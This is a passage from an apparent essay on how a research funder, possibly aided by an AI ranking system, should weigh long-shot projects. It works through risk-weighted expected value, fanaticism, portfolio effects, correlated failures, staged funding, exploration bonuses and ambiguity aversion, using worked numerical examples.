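So A beats B. But C is worth 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.1 and D 0.10² × 2,000 = 20, so D beats C. This funder makes both common choices while counting every QALY equally.

For projects that deliver one benefit or nothing, the formula simplifies to *r*(*p*) × QALYs. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², Likely is worth 0.81 × 1,000 = 810 and Long shot is worth 0.0004 × 100,000 = 40. This makes Likely worth about twenty times as much as Long shot, even though Long shot has more than twice the expected QALYs.

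Squaring is a strong form of risk aversion, but a much weaker one also reverses the ranking. Let *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, so that *k* = 1 is risk-neutral and a higher *k* is more cautious. The two projects tie when 45ᵏ = 100, which gives a *k* of about 1.21. Here are the scores of the four projects whose chances are known:

| Project | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.21 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 2,000 | 880 | 283 | 40 |
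| Likely | 900 | 880 | 854 | 810 |
| Severe disease | 600 | 519 | 424 | 300 |
| Rescue | 120 | 93 | 66 | 36 |

A funder can judge these values of *k* by asking what certain benefit is as good as a 50% chance of 1,000 QALYs. A risk-neutral funder would answer 500. At *k* = 1.21 the answer is about 432, which many people would think reasonable, and at *k* = 2 it is 250. The funder can also ask how much extra benefit makes up for a slightly lower chance of success. For a 1% relative fall in the chance, the benefit must rise by about *k* per cent, so a funder that wants 1.3% more benefit in return will already choose Likely.

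The top value in the table, *k* = 2, is harder to accept because Long shot barely beats Rescue there and loses at 2.04, even though Long shot's expected benefit is nearly 17 times as large. A designer who picks *p*² because it is a tidy example of risk aversion will build a system that almost never recommends a long shot by itself.

The coin toss also doesn't settle how a funder should treat a 2% chance, because different *r* functions can agree at 50% and disagree at 2%. People often give small chances more weight than the odds justify. Long shot is the better choice if *r*(0.02) is more than a hundredth of *r*(0.9). If *r*(0.9) is 0.88, for instance, *r*(0.02) has to be more than 0.0088.

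It can be impossible to tell from a funder's choices between all-or-nothing projects whether it is using diminishing value or risk weighting. Ranking projects by *p* × *x*ᵃ gives the same order as ranking them by *p*ᵏ × *x* if *k* = 1/*a*, so a funder that raises QALYs to the power 0.83 will fund the same projects as one that raises chances to the power 1.21. Their reasons differ, however, and only the first funder has to explain why later patients count for less. Choices with more possible results, such as the Allais pairs, can show which method a funder is using.

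### Paying for something that was free

Buchak's rule has a drawback when decisions come in stages. Suppose the funder with *r*(*p*) = *p*² holds option A, a certain 1,000 QALYs. Next year it will learn whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If so, it may exchange its 1,000 QALYs for a 10-in-11 chance of 2,000. That chance will then be worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so the funder will accept.

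But if the funder plans to accept the exchange, option A becomes option B, which it currently thinks is worse. It would therefore give up to 9.9 QALYs today to have the offer withdrawn, although it could keep option A without giving up anything by refusing the exchange next year. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) describes several such traps, called money pumps, in which someone's preferences lead to a sure loss. Philosophers use them to defend the axioms, including independence.

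Research funders make decisions in stages, often releasing more money after early results, so this trap could arise in practice. One way out is what Kosonen and others call resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it unless something unexpected happens. A funder that decided today to refuse next year's exchange, and kept to that, would pay nothing. But next year it would have to explain why an old plan should outweigh what then looks like the better option.

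### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Expected value has the opposite problem. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

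The problem also arises with finite prizes. Wilkinson uses *fanaticism* for the view that some finite prize is always big enough to make a gamble better than a sure benefit, however small the chance and however large the benefit. A funder that ranks projects by expected value and accepts applicants' figures would be easy to exploit, because an applicant whose odds are a thousand times worse than everyone else's could rank first by promising more than a thousand times the benefit. Philosophers call a version of this Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return.

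It is hard for a sensible rule to refuse such offers, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a 99.8% chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

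Any rule for comparing such gambles must therefore do one of three uncomfortable things:

- It can be **reckless**, trading any sure benefit for a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize.
- It can be **timid**, sometimes refusing a prize of any size to avoid a slight drop in the chance of winning.
- It can give up transitivity, so that each swap is an improvement but the last ticket is not better than the first.

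Risk aversion of Buchak's kind doesn't prevent recklessness. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², each swap still multiplies the ticket's value by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98, so the person accepts them all. Squaring a small chance makes it far smaller, but a larger prize can always make up for that unless *u* has an upper bound.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, partly on the grounds that people's intuitions about small chances are poor. In one experiment Wilkinson cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Wilkinson calls treating a 1% chance as zero "clearly foolish", and thinks the intuition against fanaticism may be no more reliable.

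The rest of the case is that rejecting fanaticism commits someone to one of two results, both of which Wilkinson finds absurd. Suppose a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize, however large, is never better than a sure 1,000 QALYs. If such a chance could still be better than a smaller sure benefit, such as 1 QALY, then multiplying the sure benefit and the prize by 1,000 changes the ranking, though the two choices have the same structure. If it could not, there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

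Another argument relies on uncertainty about things the choice can't affect. The total value of the world includes whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley, and nobody knows exactly how good or bad that was. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding it to both options can give the risky one at least as high a chance as the safe one of reaching any given level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. Almost everyone agrees that such an option is better. Someone who rejects fanaticism must then choose the gamble while ignorant of the Indus Valley's history, even though they know that learning it, whatever it turned out to be, would make them stop preferring the gamble.

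These arguments count more against confidently rejecting fanaticism than against being unsure about it. Christian Tarsney is unsure, according to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Tarsney thinks sceptics should allow their preferences to be incomplete, so that they don't have to judge either option better. A person can accept that, but a system that must rank every proposal would need another way to order the ones it can't compare.

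### Ignoring very small chances

Bradley Monton rejects fanaticism more directly, arguing in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that decision-makers should treat very small chances as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton's main argument is that people who always maximise expected utility can end up, with high probability, poor and close to death for no good reason. A good long-run average doesn't help someone who lives once and will never make enough bets to expect the rare win. Wilkinson replies that this may be right for a person's own life, but how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and across all of them the rare wins do happen.

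In the simplest version that Kosonen discusses, the decision-maker drops every outcome whose chance is below a threshold *t*, scales up the remaining chances so that they sum to 1, and maximises expected utility:

value = (sum of *p* × *u* over outcomes with *p* ≥ *t*) ÷ (sum of *p* over the same outcomes)

Suggestions for the threshold *t* vary widely. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks reasonable people can set different thresholds.

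A more serious problem is that the result depends on how the outcomes are described. Suppose Long shot's 2% chance comes from screening 1,000 molecules, each with a 1-in-50,000 chance of being the one that works. The outcome "a molecule works" has a 2% chance, which is well above Buffon's threshold. But if each molecule's success is listed as a separate outcome, every one falls below the threshold, and the project is valued at nothing. An AI could therefore reduce a proposal's estimated value to zero by describing its outcomes in more detail, without learning anything new about it.

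Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by their value, so that the 1,000 successes count as one outcome if they would all produce 100,000 QALYs. This fails if the benefits differ even slightly between molecules. A better method is what Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and disregards only the extremes, except to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. With Buffon's threshold and 1,000 slightly different benefits, the funder would disregard only the best four molecules and still count almost all of Long shot's value.

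Tail discounting still treats nearly equal chances very differently at the threshold. If *t* is 1 in 10,000, a chance just above it of a single QALY beats a chance just below it of any number of QALYs. Among proposals below the threshold, excluding improbable events also makes the decision-maker indifferent between a small chance and a far smaller one, as Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*. Just above the threshold, a large enough prize can still outweigh any sure benefit.

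Small chances also add up across decision-makers. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator rounds that chance down to zero, nobody fires, even though they would almost certainly have stopped the asteroid if they had all fired. The operators could avoid this by considering what everyone else can do, but then the right decision for one operator depends on how many others exist, even if they never interact.

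### Which arguments apply to a 2% chance

The proposed thresholds are all far too low to exclude Long shot. Its 2% chance is 200 times Buffon's threshold and 40 trillion times Monton's. A funder that dismisses the project as too unlikely to consider is making something like the mistake in the insurance experiment. If a designer adds a 5% cut-off to stop the system recommending far-fetched projects, the system will reject every project like Long shot, without anyone having defended that as an attitude to risk.

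The devil's bargains don't settle the choice either. Getting from Likely to Long shot in steps that each cut the chance by 0.1% of its current value would take about 3,800 steps. Each step would raise the benefit by only 0.12%, whereas each of the devil's bargains raised it tenfold. It is ordinary caution to refuse so small a gain, even though refusing a tenfold gain over such a small drop in chance looks timid.

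Even a funder who accepts fanaticism can choose Likely. Fanaticism requires only that *some* prize be large enough to justify a long shot, and with *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 2% chance would need a prize of just over 2 million QALYs to match Likely. A funder who uses this formula also passes Wilkinson's test, because multiplying all the benefits by the same number never changes the funder's ranking.

A version of Wilkinson's argument from the Indus Valley does apply at 2%. It requires only that the risky option have the higher expected value, as Long shot does. With enough uncertainty about how much good exists elsewhere, Long shot gives at least as good a chance as Likely of reaching any given total, so caution no longer justifies choosing Likely. A funder can reply that it is responsible for the difference its own money makes, not for the total value of history. That is a natural view for a public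 body, but a defence of choosing Likely has to include it. The arguments about Allais choices, staged decisions and identical gains to different patients also apply in full, since none of them depends on the chance being tiny.

A funder can protect itself from fantasies without penalising Long shot. One way is to put a very high ceiling on the value of any one project:

*u*(*x*) = *M*(1 − *e*^(−*x*/*M*))

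Here *M* is the ceiling and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If *M* is 1 billion QALYs, roughly 14 years of full health for everyone in the United Kingdom, a one-in-a-billion chance can never be worth more than 1 QALY, however large the promised benefit. The objection to diminishing value still applies in principle, since patients beyond the ceiling would gain as much as anyone else, but the curve is almost straight at the scale of an ordinary grant. To the nearest QALY, Long shot still scores 2,000 and Likely 900, so the funder can adopt the ceiling before deciding how cautious to be about a 2% chance.

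## Judging the whole portfolio instead of each project

Under the rule *r*(*p*) = *p*², Likely beats Long shot by 810 to 40, but that comparison assumes the funder makes only one grant. Most funders make dozens or hundreds, and patients benefit from the total. A funder can apply its rule to each project and add up the scores, or it can add up the benefits and apply the rule once. A risk-neutral funder gets the same answer either way, because expected values add, but a risk-averse funder can get opposite answers.

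### One attitude, two rankings

Suppose the funder has £100 million, enough for ten projects like Likely or ten like Long shot. The benefits don't overlap, and the projects succeed or fail independently. Scored one at a time, the likely projects win by 8,100 to 400. To score the total, Buchak's formula treats each extra success as a further improvement:

score = benefit per success × [P(at least 1)² + P(at least 2)² + P(at least 3)² + …]

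Ten long shots have an 18.3% chance of at least one success and a 1.6% chance of at least two. Further successes are too unlikely to matter:

100,000 × (0.183² + 0.016²) ≈ 3,400

Ten likely projects are almost certain to produce six successes. Their chances of at least seven, eight, nine and ten are 98.7%, 93.0%, 73.6% and 34.9%:

1,000 × (6.00 + 0.987² + 0.930² + 0.736² + 0.349²) ≈ 8,500

The likely projects still win, but by much less. With a hundred of each, the long shots win. They have an 86.7% chance of at least one success, and the chances of at least two, three, four and five are 59.7%, 32.3%, 14.1% and 5.1%. The squares of these five chances sum to about 1.236, so the long shots score 123,600.

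| Portfolio | Expected QALYs | Scored one at a time | Scored as a total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 likely projects | 9,000 | 8,100 | 8,500 |
| 10 long shots | 20,000 | 400 | 3,400 |
| 100 likely projects | 90,000 | 81,000 | 88,300 |
| 100 long shots | 200,000 | 4,000 | 123,600 |

The funder's attitude to risk is the same in every row. Squaring gives much less weight to small chances, but the chance that at least one of a hundred independent long shots helps someone is no longer small. For large portfolios, the rule comes close to subtracting 0.56 standard deviations from the average. The average grows in proportion to the number of projects, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the penalty shrinks relative to the average. In this example, the long shots start to score higher at about 40 projects of each kind.

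This is a problem for a system that builds a portfolio one grant at a time. The first long shot adds 40 to the score, while the hundredth adds about 1,590. A system that always adds whichever project raises the total most will start with a likely project and never switch. Even after 99 likely projects, another likely project adds about 890 and a long shot only about 105. Paired comparisons, like the ones Stanford Impact Labs used, have the same weakness. The system has to compare whole portfolios to find the better one.

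### When projects fail together

The 123,600 depends on independence. If all hundred long shots rest on one biological mechanism, they all work or all fail, and the funder has a 2% chance of 10 million QALYs:

0.02² × 10,000,000 = 4,000

The expected value is still 200,000 QALYs, but the score has fallen by 97%, to the total the funder gets by scoring the projects one at a time. Under this rule, adding up separate scores amounts to assuming that all the projects succeed or fail together.

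Partial dependence between projects lowers the chance that at least one succeeds almost as much as full dependence does. As before, each long shot's 2% chance of success is the product of a 10% chance that the gene-delivery method works and a 20% chance that the theory about the gene is right. The hundred projects might share the delivery method, the theory, both or neither.

| What the long shots share | Chance that at least one succeeds | Score |
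|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 123,600 |
| The theory | 20% | 33,300 |
| The delivery method | 10% | 17,700 |
| Both | 2% | 4,000 |

A hundred independent likely projects, at 88,300, do better than every row except the top one. When the long shots share only the theory, the correlation between any two of them is 0.08, which most people would dismiss as negligible.

Even a risk-neutral funder has to consider the whole portfolio when projects pursue the same benefit. If all hundred long shots seek one cure worth 100,000 QALYs, a second success adds nothing. With an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, their expected value is about 87,000 QALYs, less than the 90,000 from the likely projects.

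Before relying on any portfolio score, a funder should assess which causes of failure the projects share. It can list the assumptions behind each proposal, group the proposals that share an assumption, and estimate the chance that each shared assumption holds. The chance that at least one project in a group succeeds can't be higher than the chance that the group's shared assumption holds. An AI that has read every proposal is well placed to draft the list, though specialists would need to check the estimates.

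### What portfolio theory can and can't offer

Funders usually score proposals separately and fund the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out, which ignores how the projects' risks combine. Economists have a standard method for dealing with combined risk in shares and bonds. Buzzacchi (2022), in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*, examines how much of that method applies to research.

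Buzzacchi's example has three projects. A and B use very similar methods, and experts rate both highly. C pursues the same goal by a different method and gets a mediocre rating. Their average returns are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.70, and their standard deviations are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, A and C of 0.3, and B and C of zero. Working out the pairs from these figures gives:

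| Pair | Average return per project | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.975 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| B and C | 0.825 | 0.17 |

A funder that can afford two projects and follows the ratings will choose A and B. A very cautious funder will choose B and C, even though C has the lowest rating, because C's failures don't coincide with B's. To prefer B and C, a funder must be willing to give up about 1.5 units of average return for each unit of standard deviation it avoids.

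Franzoni and colleagues, whom Buzzacchi quotes, argue that judging proposals one by one works against risky ones. Buzzacchi disagrees, because a list ordered by average rating ignores risk and puts A, the riskiest project, on top, while the portfolio approach drops it. The two positions are compatible, because the effect depends on whether reviewers mark each project down for its own risk, as *p*² does. If they do, judging the portfolio as a whole helps independent long shots. If they don't, it can only count against projects that share their risks with others.

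Fairness is also a problem, since the applicant behind A loses to someone with a worse rating. Erik Canton, an economist at the European Commission, nevertheless urged funders to consider the links between proposals, according to *Economist recommends portfolio approach to research funding* (Research Professional News, 2023).

The example assumes that returns fall symmetrically around their average, so one project's bad luck can cancel another's good luck. Long shots' returns are too skewed for that, so a funder can reduce its risk mainly by funding more of them, as Buzzacchi explains. Even that may fail if the successes vary enormously in size. Buzzacchi cites a study by Scherer and Harhoff of patents, start-ups and new drugs, in which the top tenth of each sample always produced more than 48% of the total value, and often more than 80%. For some distributions this skewed, the average never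 stabilizes, however many projects the funder backs. It does stabilize for the hundred long shots above, but only because each success is worth exactly 100,000 QALYs.

Good proposals are also scarce. A funder that expands from ten long shots to a hundred will have to accept weaker ones. If this lowers the long shots' average chance of success from 2% to about 1.55%, and the likely projects stay as good as before, the long shots no longer have any advantage over them.

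### Paying in stages

Funding more long shots becomes much cheaper if the funder can stop the failures early. Suppose each long shot has its own delivery method, that a £2 million experiment shows whether the method works, and that the other £8 million pays for the rest of the project. Nine times in ten the funder stops after the experiment, so the average cost is

2 + 0.1 × 8 = £2.8 million

With early stopping, the funder can start 35 long shots instead of 10 for about £100 million. Under *p*², the 35 long shots score about 28,200, compared with 8,500 for ten likely projects. Early stopping would save very little on the likely projects, because few of them fail. The savings on the long shots depend on running the cheap step first, and on that step being the one most likely to fail.

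Staging is even more useful when projects could fail for the same reason. If all hundred long shots depend on one delivery method, the funder can test that method once, for £2 million, before paying for the other ninety-nine. The funder also learns something from the pilot about odds it doesn't know.

Real programmes are less flexible than this. *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies* (Parkkali, 2024), a master's thesis at Aalto University, models a public funder with a fixed budget. In each period the funder receives 50 small proposals and 5 large ones, each ten times the size of a small one, and can afford about a quarter of the total. Projects last four periods. The funder sees a noisy estimate of each project's value at the start and can pay for a more accurate one later, then stop the projects that look weak. It wants to complete as many "excellent"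 projects as possible, defined as the top 2% of small projects and the top 20% of large ones. It also wants to limit the chance that the portfolio's total value falls below a target 6% under the average for 25 small projects.

| Policy | Excellent projects completed per period | Chance of missing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Small projects only, no stopping | 0.85 | about 0 |
| Mostly small, some large, no stopping | 1.01 | 1% |
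| About a third of projects stopped halfway | 1.11 | 4% |
| Almost half of projects stopped halfway | 1.14 | 13% |

The option to stop projects raises the number of excellent ones by up to 10% for a funder willing to accept more risk, but the most cautious funder gains nothing from it. This surprised Parkkali, since stopping a failing project ought to reduce risk. It happens because the model's funder must stop a fixed share of its projects every period and can't save the money for a better year, so it finishes fewer projects and spreads its risk less widely. Large projects are an exception, because reviewing them halfway protects the funder from spending much of its budget on one disappointing project. Parkkali suggests treating a large project as a cluster of small ones that depend on the same thing, which is the case described above in which an early test helped.

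The 10% shouldn't be taken as a forecast for projects like Long shot. Values in the model follow a bell curve, so a small project counts as excellent at about 26 units when the average is 20, whereas Long shot's success is worth fifty times its own average. The earlier figure of 35 long shots, however, assumes a flexible budget. If seven of the 35 pass the first test, the cost is £126 million.

Stopping rules also change what scientists propose. Curry's *Can scientific productivity be optimized?* discusses a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom in which a funder can't tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the researchers didn't try. Rewarding results encourages effort, but it pushes researchers towards safe projects that reliably produce results. An AI that recommends stopping whenever a team misses a milestone would add to that pressure. It could instead recommend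 stopping when the experiment gives a clear negative answer, and count that answer in the team's favour.

### Paying to learn

Staging means giving up on projects after bad news. A funder may also have reason to try projects that it knows little about, even when they don't look best at the moment. Computer scientists study this as the bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Playing the machine with the best record earns money now, while trying another one might reveal something better. One well-known method, UCB1, gives each option an index and picks the highest:

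index = average reward so far + √(2 ln *N* / *J*)

*N* is the number of tries across all options, and *J* is the number of tries of this option. The second term is an exploration bonus. An option tried once gets ten times the bonus of an option tried a hundred times.

Zhuo, in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, looks for such a bonus in how real laboratories behaved. From 2000 to 2015, the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion NIH programme, paid labs to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its records cover 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, and about 98% of the trials failed. Zhuo treats each protein as a slot machine and each trial as a play, and asks which decision rule best reproduces the daily choices of the four largest labs from 2005 onwards.

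A version of UCB1 that also favours newer projects fitted best at all four. Zhuo estimated it on the early years of each phase and tested it on later ones. It gave an average probability of 73% to 87% to trials the labs ran, and less than 1% to trials they didn't. The labs didn't compute this formula, but they described a similar approach of trying many proteins once each, then concentrating on those that looked promising or important.

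It is less clear whether exploring helped. Zhuo simulated how much value other rules would have produced, based on the value each lab seemed to place on different proteins. At three labs the fitted rule beat every simple alternative, including a "greedy" rule with no bonus, which did far worse. But at the Joint Center for Structural Genomics in California, a rule that explores for a while and then commits would have produced 28% more value than the fitted rule, and the greedy rule 25% more. Zhuo's figures for this lab contradict the paper's conclusion that greedy rules consistently underperformed.

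The value of exploring depends on how good the forecasts are. In the simulation for the Midwest Center for Structural Genomics, a greedy rule with perfect knowledge of the odds scored about 271,000 points, compared with 142,000 for the fitted rule using the lab's own forecasts. With the largest forecasting errors that Zhuo tried, the greedy rule fell to 107,000, while the exploring rule, with equally poor forecasts, still scored 167,000. Since AI models' scores for research proposals are about as noisy as people's, a funder using a model probably shouldn't always choose the proposals it scores highest.

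An exploration bonus is different from a taste for risk. UCB1 gives a bonus to options that have been tried little, whatever the size of their prize, and a risk-neutral funder can want that bonus because better information improves later choices. Long shot would earn no bonus if a hundred similar projects had already established its 2% chance of success. A ranking system should report the bonus separately from any adjustment for risk. The bonus should also be smaller when results come slowly, because a funder that waits ten years for an answer has few later decisions to improve. The protein labs, by contrast, made new choices every day.

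### Does spreading the cost remove the risk?

A different argument says that a public funder should ignore risk even if it makes a single grant. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published it in 1970. If *n* taxpayers share a project whose returns have standard deviation *σ*, each bears a risk of only *σ*/*n*. The cost of bearing a small risk is roughly proportional to its square, so for some constant *a* the total cost is

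*n* × *a*(*σ*/*n*)² = *aσ*²/*n*

This shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The argument doesn't need a large portfolio. In a passage that *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* quotes, Arrow and Lind say the result comes from spreading the risk of any one investment among many people, not from the government's ability to pool investments.

*Advanced therapy medicinal products and health technology assessment principles and practices* applies the theorem to health care. It lists three conditions: the government initially covers all the costs, the returns are independent of people's incomes, and the benefits are spread over a reasonably large number of people. It asserts that all three hold wherever the government or social insurers pay for care.

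The condition on costs holds. Divided among 30 million taxpayers, a £10 million grant costs each about 33p, so concern for taxpayers is a poor reason to avoid Long shot. The condition on benefits is weaker, because Arrow and Lind assumed that the government collects a project's returns and shares them out through taxes, which it can do with money but not with years of life. Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), list cases where the theorem fails because each person's share doesn't become negligible. These include benefits that go to a small section of the population and public goods, which everyone can use without dividing them up. A medical discovery can fit both cases, since the knowledge is available to everyone while the health gains go to people with one disease.

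The theorem's failure doesn't by itself justify caution. Suppose every patient whom either project helps gains 10 QALYs. Long shot then offers a 2% chance of helping 10,000 patients, and Likely a 90% chance of helping 100. People who already have one of the two diseases will want the project that might help them. But anyone who doesn't know which disease they will get is 2.2 times as likely to be helped by Long shot as by Likely (0.02 × 10,000 = 200, against 0.9 × 100 = 90). Since the gain is the same size either way, even a very cautious person in that position should prefer Long shot.

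### One funder among many

A charity with £10 million can't build a portfolio of a hundred long shots, but other funders may already be paying for the other ninety-nine. Buzzacchi points out that if two projects balance each other's risks, it makes no difference to society whether one agency funds both or two agencies fund one each. By that reasoning, the charity should score Long shot as the hundredth project in the funders' combined portfolio, at about 1,590 instead of 40. The philosopher Johanna Thoma draws on a similar effect of aggregation in her argument about whose attitude to risk an AI should follow.

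The charity may still have reason to be cautious, because its donors will judge it on its own results. It also needs to know what the others are funding. If the other ninety-nine long shots use the same delivery method, one more adds little, and a likely project or a different method would be a better use of the money.

These funders may lose their independence if they all start using the same AI. Suppose the model recommends one new field and has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each long shot in the field has a 4% chance of success, and if it is wrong, none of them can work. Each long shot still has a 2% chance on average, so no single funder would notice a difference in its own grant. But if a hundred funders each back one long shot on the model's advice, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 87% to 49%, and the portfolio's score under *p*² falls from 123,600 to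 about 72,800, below the score of the hundred likely projects.

Shared errors also make it less likely that a good proposal rejected by one funder will be accepted by another. If five funders each have an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will accept it 67% of the time. If all five follow the same model's advice, the chance falls to 20%. Human panels share prejudices too, as Karikó's long run of rejections suggests, so the real drop would be smaller than this.

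Using models from different companies would help only if those models make different mistakes. Funders could check this by running the same set of past proposals through each of their systems and comparing the errors, especially on proposals that later succeeded. They could also publish the methods and assumptions their current grants depend on, so that each funder's system could include everyone's grants when it checks for shared causes of failure.

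## Handling projects whose odds are unknown

Unknown odds has between a 0.5% and a 5% chance of producing 60,000 QALYs, so its expected value is between 300 and 3,000 QALYs, compared with 900 for Likely. A funder can apply any rule for risk to Long shot's 2% chance of success, but it needs a way to handle the range for Unknown odds before it can rank that project.

### Ellsberg's urns

People treat unknown odds differently from known ones, and no attitude to risk explains the difference. In the classic version of the earlier two-urn example, from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds an unknown mix of the two. Most people prefer the known urn whichever colour wins the prize. If they chose it to bet on red because they thought red was more likely there, they must think black is less likely there,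 and they should switch urns to bet on black.

Another of Ellsberg's examples needs only one urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because they require:

P(red) > P(black)

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

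Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the lower line leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the upper line. The choices also break statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says yellow shouldn't affect either choice because both bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball comes out.

Buchak's rule permits the Allais choices but not the Ellsberg choices. Whatever function *r* a person uses, a bet on red scores higher than a bet on black only if red is more likely. Ambiguity aversion therefore needs a separate rule. It also has limits. Many of the people Ellsberg asked still preferred the known urn when it held 49 winning balls instead of 50, but they switched once its odds became bad enough.

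Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of the information behind an estimate: how much there is, how reliable it is, and whether the sources agree. A question can be ambiguous even with plenty of evidence if that evidence conflicts. His examples of things likely to seem ambiguous included the results of research and development.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose the funder is risk-neutral, so only its treatment of the range affects the ranking. The simplest approach is to average the possible probabilities, weighting each by how likely it is to be correct. If 0.5% and 5% are equally likely, the average is 2.75% and the project is worth 1,650 QALYs.

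A funder that averages over a range of chances still has to defend its weights, because even equal weights give different results depending on how the range is described. A chance between 0.5% and 5% is the same as one success in every 20 to 200 attempts. If every number of attempts in that range is equally likely, the average chance is only about 1.3%. The project is then worth about 770 QALYs and ranks below Likely.

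Economists have proposed many alternatives, which Attema, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2018), in *Ambiguity preferences for health*, review briefly. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule, from 1989, scores each option at whichever probability in the range makes it look worst, then picks the option with the best of these scores. Unknown odds gets 300 and loses to Likely. A less pessimistic version mixes the worst and best cases, with a weight *a* on the worst:

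score = *a* × 300 + (1 − *a*) × 3,000

Unknown odds beats Likely until *a* passes about 0.78. Ellsberg's own rule mixes the worst case with the best estimate, and the weight on the best estimate, *c*, represents the decision-maker's confidence in it:

score = *c* × 1,650 + (1 − *c*) × 300

Here Unknown odds stays ahead of Likely as long as *c* is above about 0.44.

The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, keeps a weight for every possible probability. It takes the expected value under each one, applies a curve *φ* that flattens as values rise, averages the results, and converts the average back into QALYs:

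score = *φ*⁻¹(*w*₁*φ*(EV₁) + *w*₂*φ*(EV₂) + …)

A square root is one such curve, and a logarithm is a more cautious one. A funder can use either and still count every patient's QALYs equally, because the curve applies to expected values rather than to the number of patients who benefit.

The rules differ most in how they respond to expert opinion. In the table, each expert puts the chance of success at either 0.5% or 5%, and the funder weights the experts equally. Scores are in QALYs, rounded to the nearest ten.

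| Rule | Experts evenly split | Nine in ten say 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,650 | 2,730 |
| Smooth model, square root | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| Smooth model, logarithm | 950 | 2,380 |
| Worst and best mixed, *a* = 0.8 | 840 | 840 |
| Ellsberg's rule, *c* = 0.25 | 640 | 910 |
| Worst case | 300 | 300 |

The worst-case score depends entirely on the lowest estimate that the funder takes seriously, which is usually the estimate with the least evidence behind it. One reviewer who gives the project no chance would reduce its score to zero.

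The rule also undervalues a portfolio of such projects. Suppose the funder has 20 projects like Unknown odds, each independently as likely to have a 5% chance of success as a 0.5% chance. The probability that all 20 have the lower chance is about one in a million. A funder that scores each project at its worst and adds up the scores will value the portfolio as if all 20 did.

### Caution or mistake?

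Ellsberg imagined a critic complaining that ambiguity-averse people count the worst possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them at their proper weight. His cautious decision-maker answers that the best estimate rests on very little evidence. They say "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are high they want to know how badly things could go if the estimate is wrong. They want a choice that would still look acceptable in that case, even though they don't expect the worst.

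Ellsberg asked several leading economists and statisticians to reconsider their choices after he pointed out the conflict with Savage's axioms. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu were among those who followed the axioms. Others, including Ellsberg himself, broke them and still wanted to after reflection. So did Savage, the last time Ellsberg tested him. Ellsberg took this as a reason not to dismiss the choices as irrational, but he admitted that his defence of them wasn't decisive.

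Helzner (2026), in *From Insurance to Urns*, distinguishes three ways to read the choices. Many behavioural researchers treat them as a bias. Ellsberg thought they could be a reasonable response to poor information. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people may not have a complete ranking of such bets, and don't need one. On Levi's view, a system that recommends research could report that it can't rank Unknown odds against Likely, since 900 falls inside the range from 300 to 3,000. That would be honest, but the funder would still have to choose how to spend the £10 million.

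A common argument against ambiguity aversion doesn't apply to research. Suppose a person is betting on which of two colours will be drawn from an urn whose mix is unknown. Tossing a coin to choose the colour removes the ambiguity, because it gives them exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. A research funder can't do this because it can't bet on a project's failure.

The argument about double counting does apply here. If the best estimate of 2.75% is right on average, a funder that chooses Likely gives up 750 expected QALYs each time it faces this choice. The optimizer's curse may justify lowering a poorly supported estimate, but a funder that has already made that correction needs another reason to penalise ambiguity.

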